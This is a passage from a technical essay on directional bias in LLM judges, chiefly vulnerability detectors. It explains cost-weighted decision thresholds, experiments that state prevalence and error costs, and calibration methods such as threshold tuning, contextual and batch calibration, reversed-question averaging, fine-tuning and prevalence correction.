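say yes when p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

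The cut-off depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If correct verdicts also have good or bad consequences, the rule still holds, with each C standing for how much worse the wrong verdict is than the right one on the same item.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule to alerts in security operations centres. Its method also escalates very uncertain alerts slightly below the cut-off. If the weight given to a miss already covers the harm of an overlooked attack, escalating these alerts counts some of that harm twice.

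### When the judge knows nothing

A judge that learns nothing from the code can only use the prevalence as its p. The table gives the weighted error total for three such judges on 1,000 functions, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

| | 50% flawed | 1% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 500 | 990 |
| Flags nothing | 10,000 | 200 |
| Flips a coin (on average) | 5,250 | 595 |

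The judge should flag every function at 50% prevalence, which is above the 4.8% cut-off, and none at 1%, which is below it. The directional index δ is +100 points in the first case and −100 in the second, although the judge is equally ignorant and the costs are the same in both. A constant answer can therefore be a rational response to complete uncertainty. Flipping a coin gives a δ of 0 but never has the lowest cost, because its cost is always the average of the costs of flagging everything and flagging nothing.

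The same costs distinguish the two kernel-code models, which had nearly the same accuracy. On the older samples without a hint, DeepSeek-R1's 300 false alarms and 12 misses cost about 540, and GPT-4.1-mini's 20 false alarms and 296 misses cost about 5,940. If the models kept the same error rates for each class on 1,000 functions, 1% of them flawed, the order would reverse, with DeepSeek-R1 costing about 950 and GPT-4.1-mini about 250. But in both settings, the best constant answer would cost less than either model. Flagging everything would cost 314 on the kernel samples, and flagging nothing would cost 200 on the 1,000 functions.

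### When the judge knows something

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. On a balanced set, it is 80% accurate and favours neither verdict. Among 1,000 functions of which 1% are flawed, it finds 8 of the 10 flaws and raises 198 false alarms. Only 8 of the 206 functions it flags (3.9%) are flawed, which is below the 4.8% cut-off. A developer who counts a missed flaw as 20 false alarms should therefore ignore the judge even when it flags a function. Acting on its verdicts gives a total loss of 198 + 2 × 20 = 238, compared with 200 for flagging nothing.

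Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence for a flaw has to be:

say yes when evidence ratio > [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × [C_false alarm / C_miss]

The evidence ratio is how many times as common the evidence is among flawed functions as among sound ones. Here it has to exceed 99 × 1/20, or 4.95, for following the judge to be better than flagging nothing, but a yes from this judge is only four times as common among flawed functions. If a miss were more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm, following the judge would do less harm than flagging nothing.

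A stricter threshold would make the judge useful even at a ratio of 20. If its evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for flawed functions and one for sound ones, the threshold with the lowest total cost catches 46% of the flawed functions and flags 3.7% of the sound ones. That total is about 145. On a balanced test, this stricter judge would have an accuracy of 71% and a δ of −51 points. An evaluator who looked only at the balanced test would prefer the less strict version, even though its total cost in use is over 60% higher.

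The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested it on models that return a decision with a probability. The models either acted automatically or passed the item to a reviewer, and the penalty for a wrong action was ten times that for a review, which puts the cut-off for acting at 90%. For Jev on Portuguese text, this cut-off gave an average penalty of 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to labelled data. For the multilingual version of another model, Laya, the same cut-off gave 0.99, about the same as sending every item to a reviewer, because Laya's probabilities were poorly calibrated.

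### What a defence of the lean has to show

Anyone can justify a constant answer by choosing a suitable prevalence of flaws and suitable losses for misses and false alarms. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts could be defended by assuming that misses are very harmful, and GPT-4.1-mini's by assuming that flaws are rare. But for any given prevalence and loss ratio, one of two opposite constant answers has the lower expected loss, unless they tie. The kernel test varied neither quantity, so it supports neither defence.

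A judge's lean toward one verdict is defensible only if it follows the stated prevalence and the stated harm from each kind of error, changes when they change, and still lets the judge tell the two classes apart well enough to be useful. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't meet the last condition on the kernel samples, where its verdicts added almost nothing to what a developer could work out from the prevalence and the harm from each error.

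A judge's bias can look like caution but have another cause. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of 21 models answered "yes" too rarely when asked whether using a tool was wise. They then reversed the question for 16 models, asking for instance whether using the tool was a mistake. For four of these, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "No", which no ratio of error costs can justify. A judge's threshold can also shift for the wrong reason. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, some reviewing models rejected more correct work when the assistant's account grew more elaborate, although neither the share of bad recommendations nor the cost of an error had changed.

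The direct test is to vary the prevalence of flaws and the harm of each kind of error stated in the prompt, and to ask for a probability and a verdict in separate conversations. A higher prevalence should raise the probability and make a yes more likely. Making misses more harmful should make a yes more likely but leave the probability unchanged, since the harm a flaw would do is not evidence that it exists. The rule also determines the size of each change. Raising the prevalence from 20% to 80% should add 2.77 to the log-odds of a flaw. Changing a miss from a tenth as bad as a false alarm to ten times as bad should lower the cut-off for a yes from 91% to 9%, a drop of 4.61 in log-odds.

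The prompt has to state both the prevalence and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If it states only the prevalence, a judge with no information about the individual case that answers yes at both 20% and 80% may be ignoring the prevalence, or it may be treating a miss as more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

### Experiments that state the prevalence

When Laubrock told models that 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, most of them changed their answer probabilities by too little or too much. He also checked whether their criterion moved between the two shares, in 72 comparisons across models, training stages, text collections and orders of the answer options. It moved in 48, always towards "AI" at the higher share. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. Laubrock didn't tell the models how bad each kind of error would be, so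 these fixed answers could in principle reflect an assumption about that, but they give no sign that the models used the stated share in their verdicts.

A model that responded correctly to the stated share would add the same amount to its log-odds for every text. The models without assistant training came close to doing this, but the amount they added was too small. In the assistants, the shift varied much more from text to text, with a standard deviation of up to 3.14 in log-odds. Stating the share also changed how well the answers separated human from AI texts in 28 of the 72 comparisons, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. Telling these models the prevalence therefore did not simply shift their threshold.

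Part of the assistants' overshoot came from a general tendency to give more extreme probabilities. The stated share shifted the raw models' log-odds by 0.9 to 3.3 times the standard deviation among texts of the same class, and the assistants' log-odds by 2.0 to 5.3 times.

### Experiments that state the costs

Yamin and colleagues' study of emergency triage was a larger test of how newer models respond to costs. It used 1,248 versions of patient descriptions written by doctors, and six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, each at three levels of reasoning. One prompt asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. Another asked for a yes-or-no decision, either with no costs given or with one of seven cost ratios, which ranged from a missed emergency being a hundredth as bad as an unnecessary visit to its being a hundred times as bad. The researchers then worked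 out which cost ratio best explained each model's decisions, given the model's own probabilities.

With no stated costs, the models acted as if missed emergencies were worse than unnecessary visits, but how much worse depended on the model and the level of reasoning. Stated costs usually moved the decisions in the right direction:

| Models | Response to stated costs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, all levels; GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 with reasoning | Close to the stated ratio over most of the range |
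| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all levels | Right direction, but too small a change, especially at extreme ratios |
| GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning; DeepSeek V4 without reasoning | Little change |

So some current models can apply the rule when told to explicitly. Although the paper describes the costs as stated in ordinary language, its sample prompt lists them as numbers and tells the model to minimise expected cost. A user who only mentions that missed emergencies are dangerous may see a smaller effect. Most of the models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so a model could apply the stated cost ratio correctly to its own probabilities and still balance the two kinds of error wrongly for real patients.

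The study also offers an explanation for a deployed system's lean against sending patients to hospital. An earlier evaluation found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly built on GPT-5-mini, sent 48% of emergencies to hospital, along with about 10% of other cases. Yet GPT-5-mini's probabilities ranked the cases well. With a stated ratio of 5 or 10, the model caught roughly 50% more emergencies than the service had, with no more unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the problem was that priorities had not been stated.

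That is plausible, but a lower threshold normally raises false alarms as well as hits, so the threshold cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate, and that they could not reproduce its exact setup. The main comparison also has only 64 emergencies, which come from just four cases if each case appears in all 16 versions the study used.

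Older models were less reliable. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) told models the costs in four diagnosis tasks where they could also defer a decision. The cost ratios implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the stated ones, but some fell short and others overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and more than 25% for DeepSeek-R1.

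Asking a model which costs it uses is unreliable. The cost ratios the four models reported for a task matched only 24% to 58% of their decisions. Ratios inferred from the decisions matched 61% to 82%, but they were fitted to those same decisions, which gave them an advantage.

Small models have trouble even with simple cases. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with up to 12 billion parameters on 200 cases from 20 datasets. In one case, a student had passed none of their courses. Unnecessary support cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout cost 1,000, so offering support was the right choice whenever the probability of dropout was above 9.1%. Each case appeared with five cost ratios and eight ways of describing the choice.

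When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this share to 5–8% for three of the models. The stated costs also shifted the probabilities, by about 16 to 24 percentage points beyond sampling noise when the models answered directly. A judge whose probabilities shift with the stated costs fails the test even if its verdicts move the right way, because it treats the harm of an event as evidence that the event will happen.

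The researchers then removed one or both costs from half of the prompts and replaced them with irrelevant details. The models had to identify any missing costs and give a verdict only when the prompt included both. Answering directly, they correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases, whereas always answering that nothing was missing would have been correct in 50%. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a small model to flag a prompt that omits the costs needed for a verdict.

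## Correcting the lean

An evaluator can remove a lean without improving the judge. Without a hint, DeepSeek-R1 answered yes for 96.1% of the vulnerable kernel samples and 95.5% of the patched ones. Randomly changing 48% of those yes answers to no would bring both rates down to about 50% and the directional index δ to about zero, but discrimination (J) would also fall, from 0.6 points to 0.3. A smaller δ is therefore evidence that a correction worked only if the judge also gets more items right or its errors do less harm.

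### What the best threshold could gain

If a judge's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold on a balanced set lies midway between their centres. The accuracy there depends only on the sensitivity, d′:

best accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For DeepSeek-R1, with a measured d′ of 0.07, the best threshold would give 51.4% accuracy, about one point above its current 50.3%. A judge whose scores have an AUC of 0.80 has a d′ of 1.19, so the best threshold would raise its accuracy from near 50% to 72%. Only the second judge is worth recalibrating. This kind of gain occurred with MedGemma-27B on chest X-rays, where a new threshold raised the average of its two class rates from 50% to 82%.

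The 51.4% comes from verdicts alone and depends on the assumption that the curves have equal width, so an evaluator with access to token probabilities should calculate the AUC before rejecting a judge.

### Choosing a threshold on labelled examples

The most direct correction is to adjust the judge's threshold for answering yes, using items that have known answers and resemble those it will judge in use. The evaluator records the judge's score for each item, preferably the log-odds of yes, and sets half of the items aside. On the other half, the evaluator counts the misses and false alarms at every possible threshold, weights them by prevalence and by the harm of each error, and chooses the threshold with the lowest total. The evaluator then tests that threshold on the items set aside.

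In the earlier example of six functions, the flawed ones scored 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 and the sound ones 0.96, 0.85 and 0.80, all above the default threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.88 means the judge gets five right instead of three, and only the sound function at 0.96 is still wrongly flagged.

The threshold needs to be tested on the second half of the items because even random scores would seem to improve on the items used to choose it. With 25 items in each class, random scores would reach an average accuracy of about 58% at the best threshold. With 314 in each class, they would average 52.4%, which is still higher than the accuracy expected of DeepSeek-R1 at its best threshold. If the items are matched pairs, both members of a pair should be in the same half. Otherwise, the test will include near copies of the items used to choose the threshold.

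A threshold also applies only to the prompt that produced the scores. The hint in the kernel test moved Qwen3-Coder towards "safe" and CodeLlama towards "vulnerable", so an evaluator who changes the prompt or the model has to choose the threshold again.

### Subtracting a preference for an answer word

Some methods estimate the necessary shift without any labels. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, puts an input with no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, into the usual prompt. Whatever preference the model then shows counts as a bias, and the method removes it from every item:

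corrected log-odds = log-odds for the item − log-odds for the empty input

This is the same as dividing each answer's probability by its probability on the empty input. For the six functions, a p(yes) of 0.88 on the empty input would move the threshold to 0.88, and the judge would get five right. If p(yes) on the empty input were 0.70, the judge would still answer yes to all six.

Batch calibration instead subtracts the average log-odds of all the items in a batch. For the six functions, that average corresponds to a probability of 0.92. The judge's verdict is then yes for the functions at 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and four of its six verdicts are correct. Its δ is zero, but it is less accurate than with the threshold chosen from labels.

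Both methods subtract one number from every score, so they cannot change the order of the items or the AUC. Batch calibration also depends on the class mix. It subtracts the average score, which usually leaves about half of the items on each side of the threshold. In a program with 10 flawed functions among 1,000, it would therefore flag roughly 500.

Guo and Yuan compared such methods on their five models, with eight labelled examples in the prompt and equal numbers of both classes. Of 86 combinations of model and word pair, 45 had collapsed. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 and spoiled 2 of the 41 that had worked. A variant that subtracts the model's preference for the same item when the prompt contains no examples repaired 4 and spoiled 5. Batch calibration rebalanced all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the corrected scores contained no information about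 which class an item belonged to.

Guo and Yuan infer that the bias does not depend on the item, because one shared offset restored balance in all 45 cases. But subtracting the average would also balance purely random scores. The 36 cases where accuracy also recovered are better evidence, since they show that the models had usable information behind a one-sided verdict. On three further word pairs, batch calibration balanced the yes-rate in all 298 collapsed conditions but restored accuracy in only 207.

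The empty input often failed because it captured too little of the lean. In the 38 most extreme cases, Guo and Yuan divided the preference on empty inputs by the average preference on real items. Contextual calibration restored balance in none of the 18 cases where this ratio was below 0.55, but in four of five where it was 0.8 or more. The rest of the lean can come from the examples in the prompt. For one diffusion model, the correction worked with up to 16 examples, but with 24 the model gave the same answer to every item again.

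The tasks were easy, such as telling good film reviews from bad. An evaluator should expect more cases like the nine when the scores contain little information, as was probably true of DeepSeek-R1 on the kernel test.

### Averaging over reversed questions

A judge that leans towards the word "yes" needs a different remedy, because the size of that pull can vary from item to item. The evaluator asks both "Does this function have a flaw?" and "Is this function free of flaws?", then combines the two answers:

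score for "flawed" = (log-odds of yes to the first question − log-odds of yes to the second) / 2

Suppose the code alone puts the log-odds of "flawed" at +0.5 for a flawed function and −0.5 for a sound one, and the judge adds 3 to the log-odds of yes on every question. The two questions then give 3.5 and 2.5 for the flawed function, for a combined score of +0.5. They give 2.5 and 3.5 for the sound function, for a combined score of −0.5. The judge answers yes to all four questions, but the combined scores are right about both functions. The added amount cancels even if it differs between functions, as long as it is the same for both questions about one function.

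The evaluator needs token probabilities or repeated samples for this method, because two yes answers about the same function contradict each other and don't show which is right. The method also doesn't correct a bias towards a verdict rather than towards the word "yes". If the judge adds 3 to "flawed" instead of to "yes", the combined scores are 3.5 and 2.5, and both functions still count as flawed.

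Ok and colleagues tested the same principle on the order of answer options. They compared it with a method that estimates a preference for particular letters from 5% of the questions and divides it out. The table covers questions with at least three options. It shows the flip rate and the positional skew (how unevenly the flipping answers fall on the letters), which are the two factors of their bias score.

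| Correction | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy | Same wrong option in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide out letter preference, estimated by reordering options | 0% | −32% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Divide out average letter probability | −3% | −39% | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Combine original and reversed order | −42% | −24% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Divide out average letter probability, then combine orders | −43% | −46% | +2.9 points | +6.8 points |

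The percentages in the first two columns are geometric averages over model-benchmark pairs, which is why 42% is higher than the one third of all flips that combining orders removed. Dividing out the preference mainly reduced the skew, while combining orders mainly reduced the flips. As a check, Ok and colleagues also assigned the same preferences to the wrong letters before dividing, which increased the skew.

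The choice between them depends on whether the evaluator wants to score one model or compare several. Without a correction, moving every correct answer to one letter could change a model's accuracy by 16.7 points on average. Each of the first three methods reduced this to between 8 and 10 points, and the combination in the last row reduced it to 4.6. But dividing out the preference did not make comparisons between models less dependent on the order of the options, which still decided which of two models scored higher in 15.4% of comparisons. Combining orders lowered this to 10.6%.

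With two options, reversing the order puts each option once in each place, so any constant letter preference cancels. With more than two, only part of the preference cancels. If there are four options, for example, those at A and D swap places, which cancels a preference for A over D but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. Reversing the options also leaves the question unchanged, so it cannot remove a lean towards affirming or towards the verdict "flawed".

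### Changing the prompt

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest correction to try because it requires no access to probabilities. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured how many errors it fixes. Nine models labelled online comments as toxic or not, at first given only the category's name. The researchers then added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples or both, and also tried examples selected by a program. These additions corrected 34.8% of the initial errors. Errors that a model had made with high stated confidence were especially likely to remain.

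A rescue rate, the share of wrong answers that a new prompt corrects, doesn't show how much accuracy improves. The new prompt can also spoil correct answers, and Casanova and colleagues call the share that it spoils the corruption rate. If accuracy is a at the start, then:

new accuracy = a + (1 − a) × rescue rate − a × corruption rate

If a judge is 80% accurate, a prompt that corrects 34.8% of its wrong answers adds about 7 points. If the prompt also makes 8.7% of the correct answers wrong, the gain disappears.

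A prompt can also reach a high rescue rate without improving discrimination. A prompt that switches a judge from always answering no to always answering yes rescues every error but makes every correct answer wrong. Replacing the verdicts with coin tosses would rescue half of the errors, more than the prompts did. The 34.8% rescue rate therefore shows that many verdicts are hard to change, but not whether the changes reflect better discrimination.

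Prompts shifted the models' leans. The researchers gave the models definitions from other datasets. One such definition limited hate speech to attacks on identity groups, while the dataset being judged counted any disruptive behaviour in a game. The wrong definitions changed the verdicts systematically, but the models' stated confidence did not fall. A user could therefore move the threshold the wrong way without being able to tell from the confidence scores.

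Choosing a different model may help more than rewriting the prompt. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy tended to be higher when the explanation was closer to the definition, with a moderate correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. The models date from 2023 to early 2025. Toxicity also has several reasonable definitions, so a prompt can correct a misunderstanding about what to look for. A prompt may help less in code review, where a model can know what a use-after-free is and still miss one.

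Among newer judges, the direction of errors also depends more on the model than on the reasoning effort. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared default and low reasoning effort on a task with an average accuracy of about 96.5%. Its "leniency" figure, which matches the share of errors on the lenient side, was 69.2% at default effort and 66.9% at low effort. By contrast, 97.2% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 109 errors were lenient, compared with 38.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 70.

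### Fine-tuning moves the direction

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task. Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned three models on each of five vulnerability datasets. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They conclude that the base model's lean outweighs the effect of fine-tuning and is hard to correct.

Their results do not support that conclusion. The table gives the Directional Failure Index (DFI) on the older kernel samples.

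| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 (8B) | DeepSeek-R1 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified) | −26.9 | −41.4 | Not listed |
| Devign | −90.9 | −3.7 | −43.5 |
| LineVul | −52.9 | −88.1 | −98.6 |
| MegaVul | −25.2 | −53.2 | −38.9 |
| PrimeVul | −68.3 | −92.4 | −86.3 |
| VDISC | −38.7 | +86.3 | −31.5 |

Llama 3.1 leaned moderately towards "safe" before fine-tuning. Training on VDISC made it lean strongly towards "vulnerable", while training on PrimeVul made it lean extremely towards "safe". The two results are 179 points apart. The base model also matters, because VDISC left the other two models leaning towards "safe". The class mix of the training data cannot explain this difference. Zibaeirad and Vieira repeated the vulnerable examples in VDISC 15 to 20 times, so roughly half of each model's training examples were vulnerable.

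Discrimination, however, hardly changed. Dividing each variant's accuracy by its coverage gives its accuracy on the samples it answered, which is between 48% and 52% for 14 of the 15 variants. The exception is Llama 3.1 trained on Devign, which answered only about 4% of the samples and was right on fewer than half of those. Zibaeirad and Vieira also write that fine-tuning mainly shifts the output threshold, which fits their data much better than their claim that leans resist correction.

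They write that fine-tuning often amplified DeepSeek-R1's "paranoid" prior, but all five fine-tuned variants lean towards "safe". The unmodified DeepSeek-R1 in their results, with a DFI of +94.8, has 7 billion parameters, while the fine-tuned variants have 32 billion. Without a result for the unmodified 32B model, nobody can tell whether fine-tuning reversed the model's lean or the larger model already leaned towards "safe". The reported accuracy losses of 0.6 to 29.1 points also equal the differences between the 7B model and the 32B variants on the older samples, so they do not measure the effect of fine-tuning.

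Qwen3-4B shows the largest apparent improvement. Its overall accuracy rose from 11.9% to between 40.2% and 50.4%, depending on the training data. Most of the gain came from answering more often, as Zibaeirad and Vieira acknowledge. Coverage on the older samples rose from 36.9% to between 80.3% and 96.3%, and accuracy on the answered samples ended at 50% to 52%. A model that started answering every question at random would show a similar gain.

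The experiment is weak evidence about what fine-tuning on good data could do. When a security fix touches several functions, the training datasets often list them all under the same vulnerability, with conflicting labels. Zibaeirad and Vieira count 51 "safe" labels on surrounding functions for each "vulnerable" label on the function with the flaw. They also report that accuracy stayed near chance on a balanced test using the same kind of data as the training set, even on examples from the training portion. The models had apparently not learned to separate the classes there either, so they had little to carry over to the kernel.

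### Training on pairs and rewarding correct reasoning

Zibaeirad and Vieira suggest training on matched pairs as a remedy, but they did not test it. The idea is that ordinary training can reduce its error by shifting every score up or down, whereas a loss that depends on the difference between the two members of a pair gives no credit for such a shift. A common form is:

loss = −log σ(score of vulnerable version − score of patched version)

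The function σ turns the difference into a probability, so the loss falls as the vulnerable version scores further above the patched one. Adding 3 to both scores does not change the loss, so the loss does not determine where the threshold should be, and the evaluator still has to choose one afterwards.

A model trained on pairs can also learn to rely on cues unrelated to the flaw. In most of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the patched version was longer, so a model could learn to give shorter functions higher scores without recognising any flaws. A gain after training on pairs is therefore convincing only if it persists on pairs where length doesn't indicate which version is patched.

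A second approach rewards the explanation as well as the verdict. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 36.4% of correct verdicts from ten models rested on invented or irrelevant reasoning. They then trained 8-billion-parameter models on 4,041 vulnerable and 4,116 patched samples. They first trained the models to imitate reasoning laid out as a graph of causes and effects, then rewarded reasoning that matched the real cause of the flaw.

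The researchers counted a success only if both the verdict and the reasoning were right. By that standard, their method raised the F1 score by an average of 18.9% over the methods they compared it with. The trained model reached 75.47%, close to the 76.11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model from 2025. GPT-5 helped write the reference explanations and also graded the models' reasoning, so a model might score higher by explaining flaws the way GPT-5 does.

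This is good evidence of better explanations, but we can't tell from an F1 score how far J rose. Even with ordinary scoring on a balanced set, a judge with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25% has the same F1, 75%, as one with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 67%. The first has a J of 50 points and no lean, while the second has a J of 33 points and a strong lean towards "vulnerable".

Results on pairs come closer to an answer. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added security rules to a model's prompt instead of training the model. The system derived these rules from past vulnerabilities. One rule requires a program to check that a server's certificate matches the server's name. On PrimeVul, the model got both members right in 17.2% of pairs. This was a relative gain of 32.3% over the best competing method, so that method must have reached about 13%.

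A four-point gain in "both right" can come from better recognition or from changing the verdict more often, as happened when GPT-4 reasoned step by step on the same dataset. The share of reversed pairs would distinguish the two. Zhu and colleagues' other figures suggest that discrimination remained modest. A recall (TPR) of 37.7% and an F1 of 45.0% imply that about 56% of the "vulnerable" verdicts were right. If half of the test items were vulnerable, the FPR was about 30% and J was about 8 points.

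The same paper describes two methods that do use training. R2Vul rewards structured reasoning, and ReVD trains on triplets of examples and on preferences between answers. For any of these methods, a higher J on held-out pairs after training than before would show improved discrimination.

### Correcting a count instead of the verdicts

An evaluator who only needs to know how many items are positive can sometimes leave the verdicts alone. A judge with known error rates reports a share of FPR + J × the true share, as Collot and colleagues showed for language-model judges. Solving for the true share gives:

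estimated share of positives = (yes-rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Collot and colleagues' better judge had a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 15%. If it flags 27.2% of a new set of responses, the corrected estimate is (27.2 − 15)/(76 − 15), or 20%. The uncorrected 27.2% would be more than a third too high.

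The estimate divides by J, which multiplies any error in the yes-rate by 1/J. For this judge, an error of one percentage point moves the estimate by 1.6 points. For DeepSeek-R1 on the kernel samples, with a J of 0.006, the same error moves the estimate by about 167 points. A yes-rate of 95.8% would give an estimate of 50%, while 96.8% would give 217% and 94.8% would give −117%. A yes-rate measured on 628 samples has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance alone could produce such results. The interval for DeepSeek-R1's J also includes zero, so even the sign of the denominator is uncertain.

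Errors in the measured TPR and FPR matter as well. If the three rates come from separate samples and x is the true share, the standard error of the estimate is roughly:

√[Var(yes-rate) + (1 − x)² × Var(FPR) + x² × Var(TPR)] / J

Here Var is the square of each rate's standard error. Suppose the evaluator measures the better judge's TPR on 100 labelled positive items, its FPR on 100 labelled negative items, and its yes-rate on 1,000 new items, of which 20% are positive. The standard error is then 5.4 points, mostly from the FPR. Judging a million new items would lower it only to 4.9, so labelling more negative items would help much more.

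The correction is not always worth the effort. If the evaluator instead labelled 200 random items from the new set and counted the positives, the standard error would be 2.8 points, about half as large. The formula is useful when the labels already exist or can be reused for many sets. It is also useful for comparing two sets with similar shares of positives, because an error in the FPR then shifts both estimates by nearly the same amount and mostly cancels in the difference.

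This correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new items as on the labelled ones. If the new set contains trickier negatives and the FPR rises from 15% to 20%, the formula gives 27% when the true share is 20%. The rates also have to be measured with the same prompt, on items that resemble the new ones in everything except the share of positives. Even then, the formula corrects only the estimated share of positives. A developer who wants to know which functions to fix still has to use the original verdicts, including their misses and false alarms.
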